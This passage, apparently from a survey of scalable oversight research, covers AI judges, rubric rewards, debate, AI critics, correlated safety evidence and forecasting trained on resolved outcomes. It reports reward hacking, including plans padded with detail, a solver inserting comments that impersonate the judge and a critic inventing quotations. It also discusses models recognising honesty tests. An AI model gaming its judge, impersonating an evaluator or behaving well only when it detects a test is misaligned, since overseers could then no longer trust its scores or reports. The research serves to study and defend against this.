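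The formula covers only one small training step from the plans the model writes now. As training continues, the plans change and the correlation may not last. Suppose the judge and the expert both rate vague plans poorly. Early on, training on the judge's preferences makes the plans more specific, and the expert's scores rise. Once every plan is specific, the judge may still prefer the ones with more detail, while the expert now sees the extra detail as padding. The products then turn negative, and further training on the judge's preferences makes the plans worse.

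*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds this into a definition of reward hacking, the general term for raising a measured reward at the expense of the real goal. By this definition, reward hacking occurs when the measured reward correlates with the true reward under some ordinary starting behaviour, but optimising the measured reward leads to a lower true reward than that behaviour did. In the paper's traffic example, average speed correlates with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed achieved a lower true reward than the human drivers.

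Ye and Benton found that the correlation fell during training and tended to fall faster with judges that were easier to exploit. Their formula usually predicted that the expert's score would rise, even when it was falling. They suspect this is partly because quality can collapse suddenly, for instance when the model starts writing incoherent or extremely long text, but improves gradually.

The initial correlation is useful for choosing between judges of the same kind, such as two rubrics, but much less useful for comparing judges from different rounds of training. On stories from the untrained model, judges from successive rounds agreed with the expert about equally well. After several hundred steps of new training, the judges from later rounds agreed with the expert more than the earlier ones did. When Ye and Benton retrained the model from the beginning, the judges from the second and third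 rounds recovered the full gap, but the judge from the first round, which had only seen reviews of stories from the untrained model, did not. The reviews collected during training apparently taught the later judges about faults that hadn't existed at the start.

### What the saving amounts to in expert hours

A tenfold reduction from 100,000 would still leave about 10,000 reviews. At the TASTE researchers' pace of 10 minutes per proposal, these would take one person about 1,700 hours, or nearly a year of full-time work. The lighter version would need 3,000 reviews, or 500 hours of work, before training could begin, and another 250 hours for each later round. A team of ten could finish a later round in three or four working days, but training would have to pause until they did.

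Even that pace may be too fast for this task. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) allowed experts 45 minutes to compare two research plans of at most 750 words each. At 22.5 minutes per plan, 10,000 reviews would take 3,750 hours. But with only about 300 training proposals, an expert would read about 33 plans for each proposal, and should review the later ones faster.

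Some of this cost could be spread over several training runs, since judges from later rounds worked when Ye and Benton retrained the same model from scratch. It is unclear whether they would also work for a stronger model, which might find different weaknesses.

It is also unclear whether human reviews would work as well as the AI expert's. Opus 4.5 followed a single prompt throughout, so the judge had one fairly stable standard to learn. When Opus 4.1 scored the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points. The researchers in TASTE barely agreed with one another on first reading, so a judge trained on their reviews would have a much less consistent standard to learn. Ye and Benton acknowledge that an AI expert is a simplification.

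Haiku and Opus also come from the same company, which may make the expert's reviews easier to imitate. Full recovery with Haiku took about a tenth of the reviews used for direct training, compared with about a third with Qwen. But the tasks also differed, so this comparison can't show whether the shared company explains the gap.

The gap between rubrics and fine-tuning is large enough that another run would probably not reverse it, but the exact factor of ten is much less certain. Because Opus, the expert here, also scores the results, full recovery only means that the model scores as well with Opus as it would after direct training, even where Opus is wrong.

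### Rubrics from reference answers and published papers

The main alternative to collecting thousands of reviews is to write a separate rubric for each training question and have an AI judge check the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this on questions in medicine and science. A language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria per question and labels each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In the simplest version, the reward is

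reward = sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria / sum of all the weights

An essential criterion has weight 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. An answer that meets two essential criteria and one optional criterion but misses one important criterion gets a reward of 2.3 / 3 = 0.77. Gunjal and colleagues got somewhat better results when the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single score from 1 to 10.

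Language models write better rubrics when they are given a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with several kinds of reward and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Models trained on a judge's plain 1–10 rating scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and training on rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer gave 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by people. A language model can therefore write rubrics about as useful as human ones if someone has already supplied a good answer.

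Research questions rarely come with reference answers, but published papers contain something similar. Goel and colleagues had one model extract up to three sets of material from each paper, each with a research goal, 15 grading criteria and a reference solution. A second model cut the criteria to ten and picked the best set from each paper. Machine-learning papers alone yielded 6,872 training goals.

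One goal is to design a system that improves the instructions language models receive for using software tools. Some criteria repeat requirements in the goal, for example that the system be fully automatic. Others come from the paper's solution, for example that the system explore varied uses of each tool and stop revising once successive versions barely change. The model being trained receives only the goal. The judge, a frozen copy of the same model, also receives the criteria and the reference solution, which makes judging easier than planning. It counts a criterion as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also meets seven general guidelines on matters such as detail, justification and cost. Plans longer than 750 words are penalised, because longer plans tend to satisfy more criteria and AI judges tend to favour them even apart from that.

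Goel and colleagues used experts only for a final test, not for training. The test used 225 hours of expert time, with 25 machine-learning experts comparing plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons, and its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This improvement is modest, but it is better evidence of real quality than the larger gains Ye and Benton measured with an AI expert, because human experts judged the plans.

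The same experts rated 84% of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This check covered only machine learning, and it can't reveal much about missing criteria. A rubric taken from one paper may also favour plans that resemble that paper's solution, even if another approach would work better.

Another weakness is that a model can satisfy some criteria by repeating the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, asked a language model which criteria could be inferred from the question alone. It picked out 31% of the criteria for Goel and colleagues' machine-learning goals and 34% for their goals from preprints. Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 3.7% by taking questions only from a paper's aims and background, and reference answers only from its methods and experiments. Some of the overlap in Goel and colleagues' criteria is intended, because a good plan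 should respect the constraints in the goal and they deliberately check for this. But those criteria are easy to satisfy, so meeting them is weak evidence of skill at planning research.

### How models game a rubric

Goel and colleagues saw over-optimisation after about 120 training steps. The judge's scores kept rising, but those from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rose as much. Later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. The judge rated the plans as more cost-efficient over time, while the stronger model rated them as less cost-efficient. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the planning model from step 100. Even so, the human experts preferred its plans for feasibility, which mainly concerned unnecessary steps and complexity, in only 36% of comparisons.

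Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of this kind of failure, one of which is that the judge marks a criterion as satisfied when it isn't. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three frontier models check the judge's decisions. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

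Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, credited claims that an answer only implied, or treated a mention of the general topic as the specific point. A research plan could get undeserved credit through the same mistakes if it named a control experiment without specifying what it controls for.

The other cause is that the rubric leaves something out, which a better judge can't fix. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. It's easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including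 something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only about 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content.

The result is less worrying for research plans than it may seem. The judges without rubrics were also AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Goel and colleagues also limited the length of the plans and stopped training early, and human experts preferred the resulting plans overall. But the experts' low rating for feasibility fits the same pattern, because adding steps to a plan can satisfy more criteria, and few criteria penalise the extra steps.

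Developers can try to repair the rubrics before training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reports that refining rubrics by comparing strong and varied answers delayed over-optimisation in health and finance. *RubricArmor* (2026) also looks for rubric defects before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies which criteria count during training, so that the model does not keep optimising against the same rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to study when the model starts to exploit them.

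Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training without consulting a stronger judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. During useful training this likelihood rises, because the model is learning to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four main runs, the likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' rubric scores. This method could save many expert checks, but it can't detect a requirement that is missing from the rubric.

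That requires someone to judge the outputs independently. Most of these experiments use a stronger AI model, but Goel and colleagues point out that a developer training the strongest available model has no stronger model to use and would need human experts. If those experts read 100 plans every 50 steps, as Opus did for Ye and Benton, each check would take about 17 hours at TASTE's pace.

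## Breaking a judgment into parts that people can check

Experts take a long time to check research plans, partly because they have to judge each plan as a whole. Decomposition is meant to reduce how much a person has to check. AI systems split a claim into sub-claims and look for the weakest, and a person judges only that one.

The claim that an honesty test shows a model to be honest depends on at least five smaller claims: the model knew the true answers, the questions gave it some reason to lie, the scoring program marked its replies correctly, the model didn't recognise the test as a test, and its behaviour on the test carries over to ordinary use. AI critics search the code and the transcripts for the weakest of these. A critic might report that the test file is named honesty_test.py and that the model could read it. A person can check this in a few minutes without knowing much about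 honesty testing, and if the critic is right, the test no longer supports the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give almost the same example, a file named scheming_test.py, of an error that an AI research agent might make and a human researcher probably wouldn't.

The conclusion fails if any one of its parts fails, so confirming a single part doesn't establish it. If the file name turns out to be harmless, the conclusion is only as reliable as the critics' choice of which part to challenge.

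### Critiques, recursive reward modelling and debate

In the simplest arrangement, a model writes critiques of a piece of work, and a person decides which of the flaws it lists are real and how much they matter. In an early experiment reported in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more flaws with this help and took little extra time. They adopted about as many of the model's critiques as they would have found on their own, and edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more of the serious ones.

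Recursive reward modelling repeats this kind of help over several generations of AI systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with tasks that people can evaluate unaided. People's feedback trains a reward model, which trains an agent, and the agent then helps people evaluate a harder task. Their feedback on that task trains the next reward model and agent. For example, people could first train one agent to check statistics and another to find earlier work, then use both when grading experiment plans. At every stage, the person still has to give the final verdict and know when a helper is wrong.

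The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. "Is this model honest?" is one such question. They expect the assumption to hold again if the model also has to explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

Debate adds an opponent. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and the other system loses. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge then has to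 settle only how long the passport takes, without considering beaches or temperatures. A debater who switches to a new line of argument, such as proposing Hawaii instead, loses.

A counting problem shows how much work this can save the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a debate before a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes working out who wins a long board game. With a single debater, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers have a proof that can be checked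 quickly.

They present this as an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and research claims rarely divide into such clear parts. In practice, debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues describe whether this holds as an empirical question for each setting.

### Testing the methods on people who don't know the answer

An experiment on oversight needs questions that the experimenters can answer but the judges can't answer alone. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts use some form of AI help to supervise a model. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the measure of success is how close the result comes to what the model achieves under expert supervision.

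Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, was an early demonstration. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects and questions about long texts they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it.

That result has been hard to extend to stronger assistants. In two later studies, *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that giving human judges extra help had no overall advantage over either an already accurate model alone or people who just consulted it. In this kind of consultation, called open consultancy, the AI adviser argues for the answer it would give on its own. Many debate experiments use a comparison that is easier to beat, in which the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time. The paper reports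 no known public test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model.

### Debates about scientific and factual claims

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran some of the experiments closest to research judgment. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 human participants across the five experiments weren't experts, and roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic.

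In the basic experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). With a single adviser assigned to one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the final score is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing. Debate helped people abandon false beliefs, but their answers were still far from reliable.

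Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of small groups. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy after the debate reached 65.3%, compared with 61.3% for individual judges in the pooled data. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. As in TASTE, keeping only confident judgments raised accuracy. A confidence threshold of 85 out of 100 raised individual accuracy to 75%, but left only 27.6% of the judgments.

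AI judges gained less consistently. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models were still far more accurate than the human participants. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people assess claims about COVID-19 more than consultancy did, but AI judges given human personas were more accurate with debate (78.5%) than people were (70.1%).

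Style can also sway the judge of a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues tested only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The two sides never both used the tactics in the same debate. If they did, the effects might partly cancel, but the judge would have to weigh two manipulative arguments, and the experiment didn't test how well people cope with that.

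Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried removing the incentive to win. Two AI advisers who disagree on a graduate-level question look for the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, each adviser either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. On 620 questions where exactly one adviser started with the right answer, weak AI judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method and 49.2% with debate. Their accuracy was 57.0% when they read arguments that the two advisers had written without any exchange.

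The comparison favours cooperation over debate, but the judge contributed little to that result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge model accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always trusting the stronger adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy. The advisers evidently agreed on the wrong answer more than a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and it leaves no dispute for a person to settle.

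### When a critic helps an AI judge

Human judges are too slow to grade every training attempt, so the critic usually has to help an AI judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which had the same proposer but no critic.

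The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mostly by reducing the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised the critic's opinion and did much less checking of its own. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before adding a critic, a developer could test whether it is better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says.

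A judge's mistakes matter more when its verdicts are used in training, because the model can learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker judge that saw no answer key. If six of the judge's eight verdicts accepted a solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

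Without the critic, the solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them, and accuracy was falling while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on the answer key. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between the best result without it and training on the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which is more useful because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

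The critic also needed a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, it won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. They instructed it to confirm correct solutions but did not reward it for doing so, and by late in training it rarely did. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. In mathematics, a capable judge can catch such false claims by redoing a calculation. A false claim that an experiment plan ignores an important confounder is much harder to dismiss, and Kenton and colleagues leave tasks of that kind to future work.

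### AI critics of research papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence on whether AI critics can find real faults in research. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and some from AI agents, which could write at most five per paper. The scientists rated each criticism for correctness, then for significance if it was correct, and then for evidence if it had any significance.

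They judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92.3% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But its correct criticisms were more often significant, and 60.0% of its criticisms passed all three tests at the highest level, compared with 48.2% for the best human. About a quarter of the criticisms from AI reviewers raised a point that no human reviewer had. In many of the incorrect ones, the AI reviewer misunderstood a subfield's methods, lost track of long supplementary files or exaggerated a minor issue.

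Experts still disagreed when they rated single criticisms. Two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but since most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Their agreement was therefore 28% of the way from chance to perfect. For significance it was 31%, and for the filtered preferences in TASTE it was a little over half. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, which is less affected when one answer dominates and gives 0.82 out of 1 for correctness. Even so, the raw 85.8% makes single criticisms look easier to judge than they were.

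Critics also miss things. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper reported every measure taken. In the honesty test, critics may likewise never attack an important sixth sub-claim if the list of five leaves it out.

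The best system also made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent about seven minutes per rating. At that pace, checking one paper's 51 comments would take about six hours. Checking only the five most important would take about 35 minutes, but the critic would have to pick the right five. AI reviewers struggled with this when the AI conference AAAI used them on its 2026 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that survey respondents found the AI reviews weak at ranking problems by significance, though they preferred them to human reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

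### Sub-questions that remain matters of judgment

Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the parts will be fuzzy too. A person can look up a file name but has to judge whether behaviour on an honesty test carries over to ordinary use. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part. If that person misjudges how relevant an experiment is, the error affects every conclusion that depends on that answer.

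They reply that decomposition still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how often that holds in alignment research. The number of parts the person has to judge also matters. Suppose someone would judge the whole claim correctly 60% of the time and each of its five parts 90% of the time. If errors on the parts are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, which is no better than judging the whole claim directly. If debate narrows the dispute to one part, the person is right about that part 90% of the time. The advantage therefore comes largely from the AI systems' choice of part, which the person has no easy way to check.

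### Ten papers that share an assumption

The other objection applies even if people judge every part correctly. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so one faulty step is enough to refute it. A safety assessment usually combines many uncertain findings, none of them decisive, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods can't recombine findings whose errors are correlated.

Adding starting odds to their example of ten papers gives an estimate of the remaining risk. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each paper doubles the odds that it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and that they show nothing about safety when it is false. The risk is then

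0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

or about a hundred times higher. Ninety more papers resting on the same assumption would still leave it at 10%. A single study that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 20% to 5% would bring the risk down to about 2.6%.

This calculation holds the 20% fixed, but ten favourable papers could change how likely the assumption is to be false. The size of that change depends on what the papers would have found if the assumption were false. Suppose that when the assumption is true, a safe system always gives a favourable result and an unsafe one does so half the time.

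| Results if the assumption is false | Chance that it is false, after ten favourable papers | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% held fixed | 20% | 10% |
| Always favourable | 33% | 17% |
| Favourable half the time, at random | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Ten favourable papers in a row nearly rule out a false assumption if it would produce random results, but they are a reason for more suspicion if it would make every system look safe. An honesty test that models can recognise is probably closer to the second case, because a dishonest model that recognises the test has a reason to behave well on it.

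Giving each AI-written paper less weight does not correct for an assumption the papers share. If each one multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, ten would leave a risk of 14%, close to the correct 10% in the fixed case. But a hundred would leave a risk of about one in 80 million, when the correct figure is still 10%. The discount has to apply to the shared assumption, so the reader needs to know which papers share it.

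Adding more AI judges runs into the same difficulty. In *SLMJury* (2026), the variance of a panel's error is proportional to

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Three independent judges cut the variance to a third of a single judge's, but with a correlation of 0.8 it falls only to 87%. The best three-judge panel in that study was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 points better than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. Critics may overlap too. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers raised the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, even though the AI models came from three different companies.

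Bowkis and colleagues mention mapping shared assumptions with Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. But someone has to know about a dependency before drawing it, and three papers can depend on one another even if no two are correlated.

They also propose having an AI agent periodically produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of work had found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would be the first agent's training score. People would have only a few studies to check, with fewer possible correlations between them. If the agent instead picked a few existing papers, people would also have less to read, but they would have to trust its judgment of which papers mattered.

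The proposal is untested, and its score rewards the condensed studies for reproducing the original conclusions, including any that are wrong because of a shared assumption. Reviewers might spot the assumption more easily in five studies than in five hundred, but they would still need evidence from outside the collection to find out whether it is true.

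## Turning an outcome that arrives later into a training label

Some of that outside evidence arrives later. If ten papers wrongly assume that models can't recognise a test, every reviewer may miss the mistake, but people can still discover it once they use the models. Developers can turn such a delayed outcome into a label for training a judge.

Suppose an AI judge gives a 70% chance that a new monitoring tool will still catch most attacks six months after its release. A developer can turn this forecast into a training example in five steps:

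1. Record the question, the forecast and the information the judge had at the time.
2. Wait six months.
3. Find out whether the tool still catches most attacks, using a rule fixed in advance.
4. Score the forecast against the outcome.
5. Use the score as a reward to update the judge.

This procedure is best developed for forecasting world events, because elections, court cases and company announcements supply many questions that get definite answers within days or weeks. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version for AI agents. The agents' forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training, as measured by testing each day's version on the same 500 questions.

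The third step requires a person or a model to determine what happened. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski et al., 2026) uses a separate language model that reads later news and never sees the forecasts. This model's task is easier than that of an AI judging proposals, because it only has to report what has already happened. The paper also discards cases that the model can't settle confidently. The model's random mistakes only add noise, but a systematic mistake, such as treating events without press coverage as if they never happened, would still teach the forecaster something false.

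### Scoring a probability against a yes or no

Most of this work uses the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For training, developers put a minus sign in front of the score so that a higher reward means a better forecast.

A single outcome can reward overconfidence. If the monitoring tool still works after six months, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Honesty pays only on average. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

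q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p = q. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the true chance.

If ten tools each have a 70% chance of lasting and seven do last, forecasting 70% for each gives an average score of (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Forecasting 90% gives a worse score of (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. The squaring is essential because, if the score were the plain distance between p and y, a forecast of 100% would average 0.30 and an honest 70% would average 0.42, so exaggerating would improve the score.

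### Old cases remove the wait but can leak the answer

Waiting six months for each label would make training very slow, so most researchers use backtesting. They pick an event that has already resolved, reconstruct what a forecaster could have known at some earlier date, and ask the model for a forecast as of that date. The label is then available immediately. But if the model's memory, its search results or the question itself contains any trace of the outcome, the model can recall the answer or guess it from clues instead of forecasting it.

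Memory is the easiest of these to limit. Developers can use only events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Published cutoffs are approximate, though. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a November 2023 meeting between presidents Biden and Xi once they told it that its cutoff was a month later. The answer may have been a guess, but they recommend leaving a gap of a few months or using only events after the model's release. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) finds that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is not a reliable substitute, because models can't reliably identify which parts of their knowledge are too recent.

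Even a faint memory of the outcome improves a forecast's Brier score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as moving the honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times the original, so the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². For example, an honest forecast of 40% for an event that happened scores 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a drop three-quarters as large as knowing the answer would produce.

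The usual check for leaked outcomes is whether a model scores better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. But a model can also do better on earlier events because it legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that an auditor can't distinguish this effect from a leak using the scores alone. The auditor can instead look for a sudden jump exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with a similar one whose cutoff came before the events.

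Later information is harder to keep out of search results. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions and used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One page about missile tests first appeared in 2017, but its owners updated it through 2023. A 2016 article had a list of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023.

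They then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had returned at least one page containing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks. Because all these questions had a leaked answer, the gap overstates the average effect on a backtest, but it is far larger than most of the training gains described below. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four defences: a date filter, an AI check of each result, date limits on other tools and a block on sites that publish the outcomes. Searching a frozen archive of old pages is safer because nobody can update it.

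Hindsight can also enter through the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone in 2025 asking a model to forecast, as of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if it was no. To prevent this, they recommend including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the question is written.

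Questions written from news reports have a similar problem. One set that Paleka and colleagues examined included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set. Descriptions of research ideas can reveal results in the same way if someone writes them from the finished paper. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) label ideas with published benchmark results in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, and they checked their test descriptions by hand for this reason.

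### Training forecasters on resolved events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each of 10,000 questions, they picked a random date while betting was open, gave the model news headlines from before that date and rewarded its forecast with the negative Brier score. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have led it to memorize the outcomes.

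The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but group relative policy optimisation still made the model badly overconfident because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and two attempts forecast 80% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.04 better if the event happens and 0.36 worse if it doesn't, so the 80% forecast scores better on average (0.8 × 0.04 is less than 0.2 × 0.36). But with two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the rewards into +1 and −1. The 100% forecast then gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in only 20%, so training favours it.

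Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100% with the division and 7.9% without it. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also distort the probabilities in other directions. In its experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

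*Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al., 2026) automates nearly the whole process. One program writes questions from news published before a given date, and the separate model described earlier settles them using later news. Turtel and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such examples, then tested it on newly generated questions and on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which also favours honest forecasts but penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The table gives Brier scores from both projects.

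| Test questions | Before training | After training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (1,265) | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151 for market prices |
| Metaculus (293) | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 for a model seven times larger |
| Generated from news (500) | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 for the same larger model |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some sets of questions are harder than others. Within each row, training clearly improved the score. The Polymarket bettors did much better than the trained model in 2025, but forecasting systems have improved since then. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes the current ones as competitive with expert human forecasters.

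Before training, Qwen3-32B did hardly better on either set than if it had always answered 50%. Part of its improvement came from better calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between the two fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. Better calibration may not help a laboratory choose fifty proposals out of a thousand. If a judge is overconfident about everything, moving all its forecasts towards 50% improves its Brier score without changing how it ranks the proposals.

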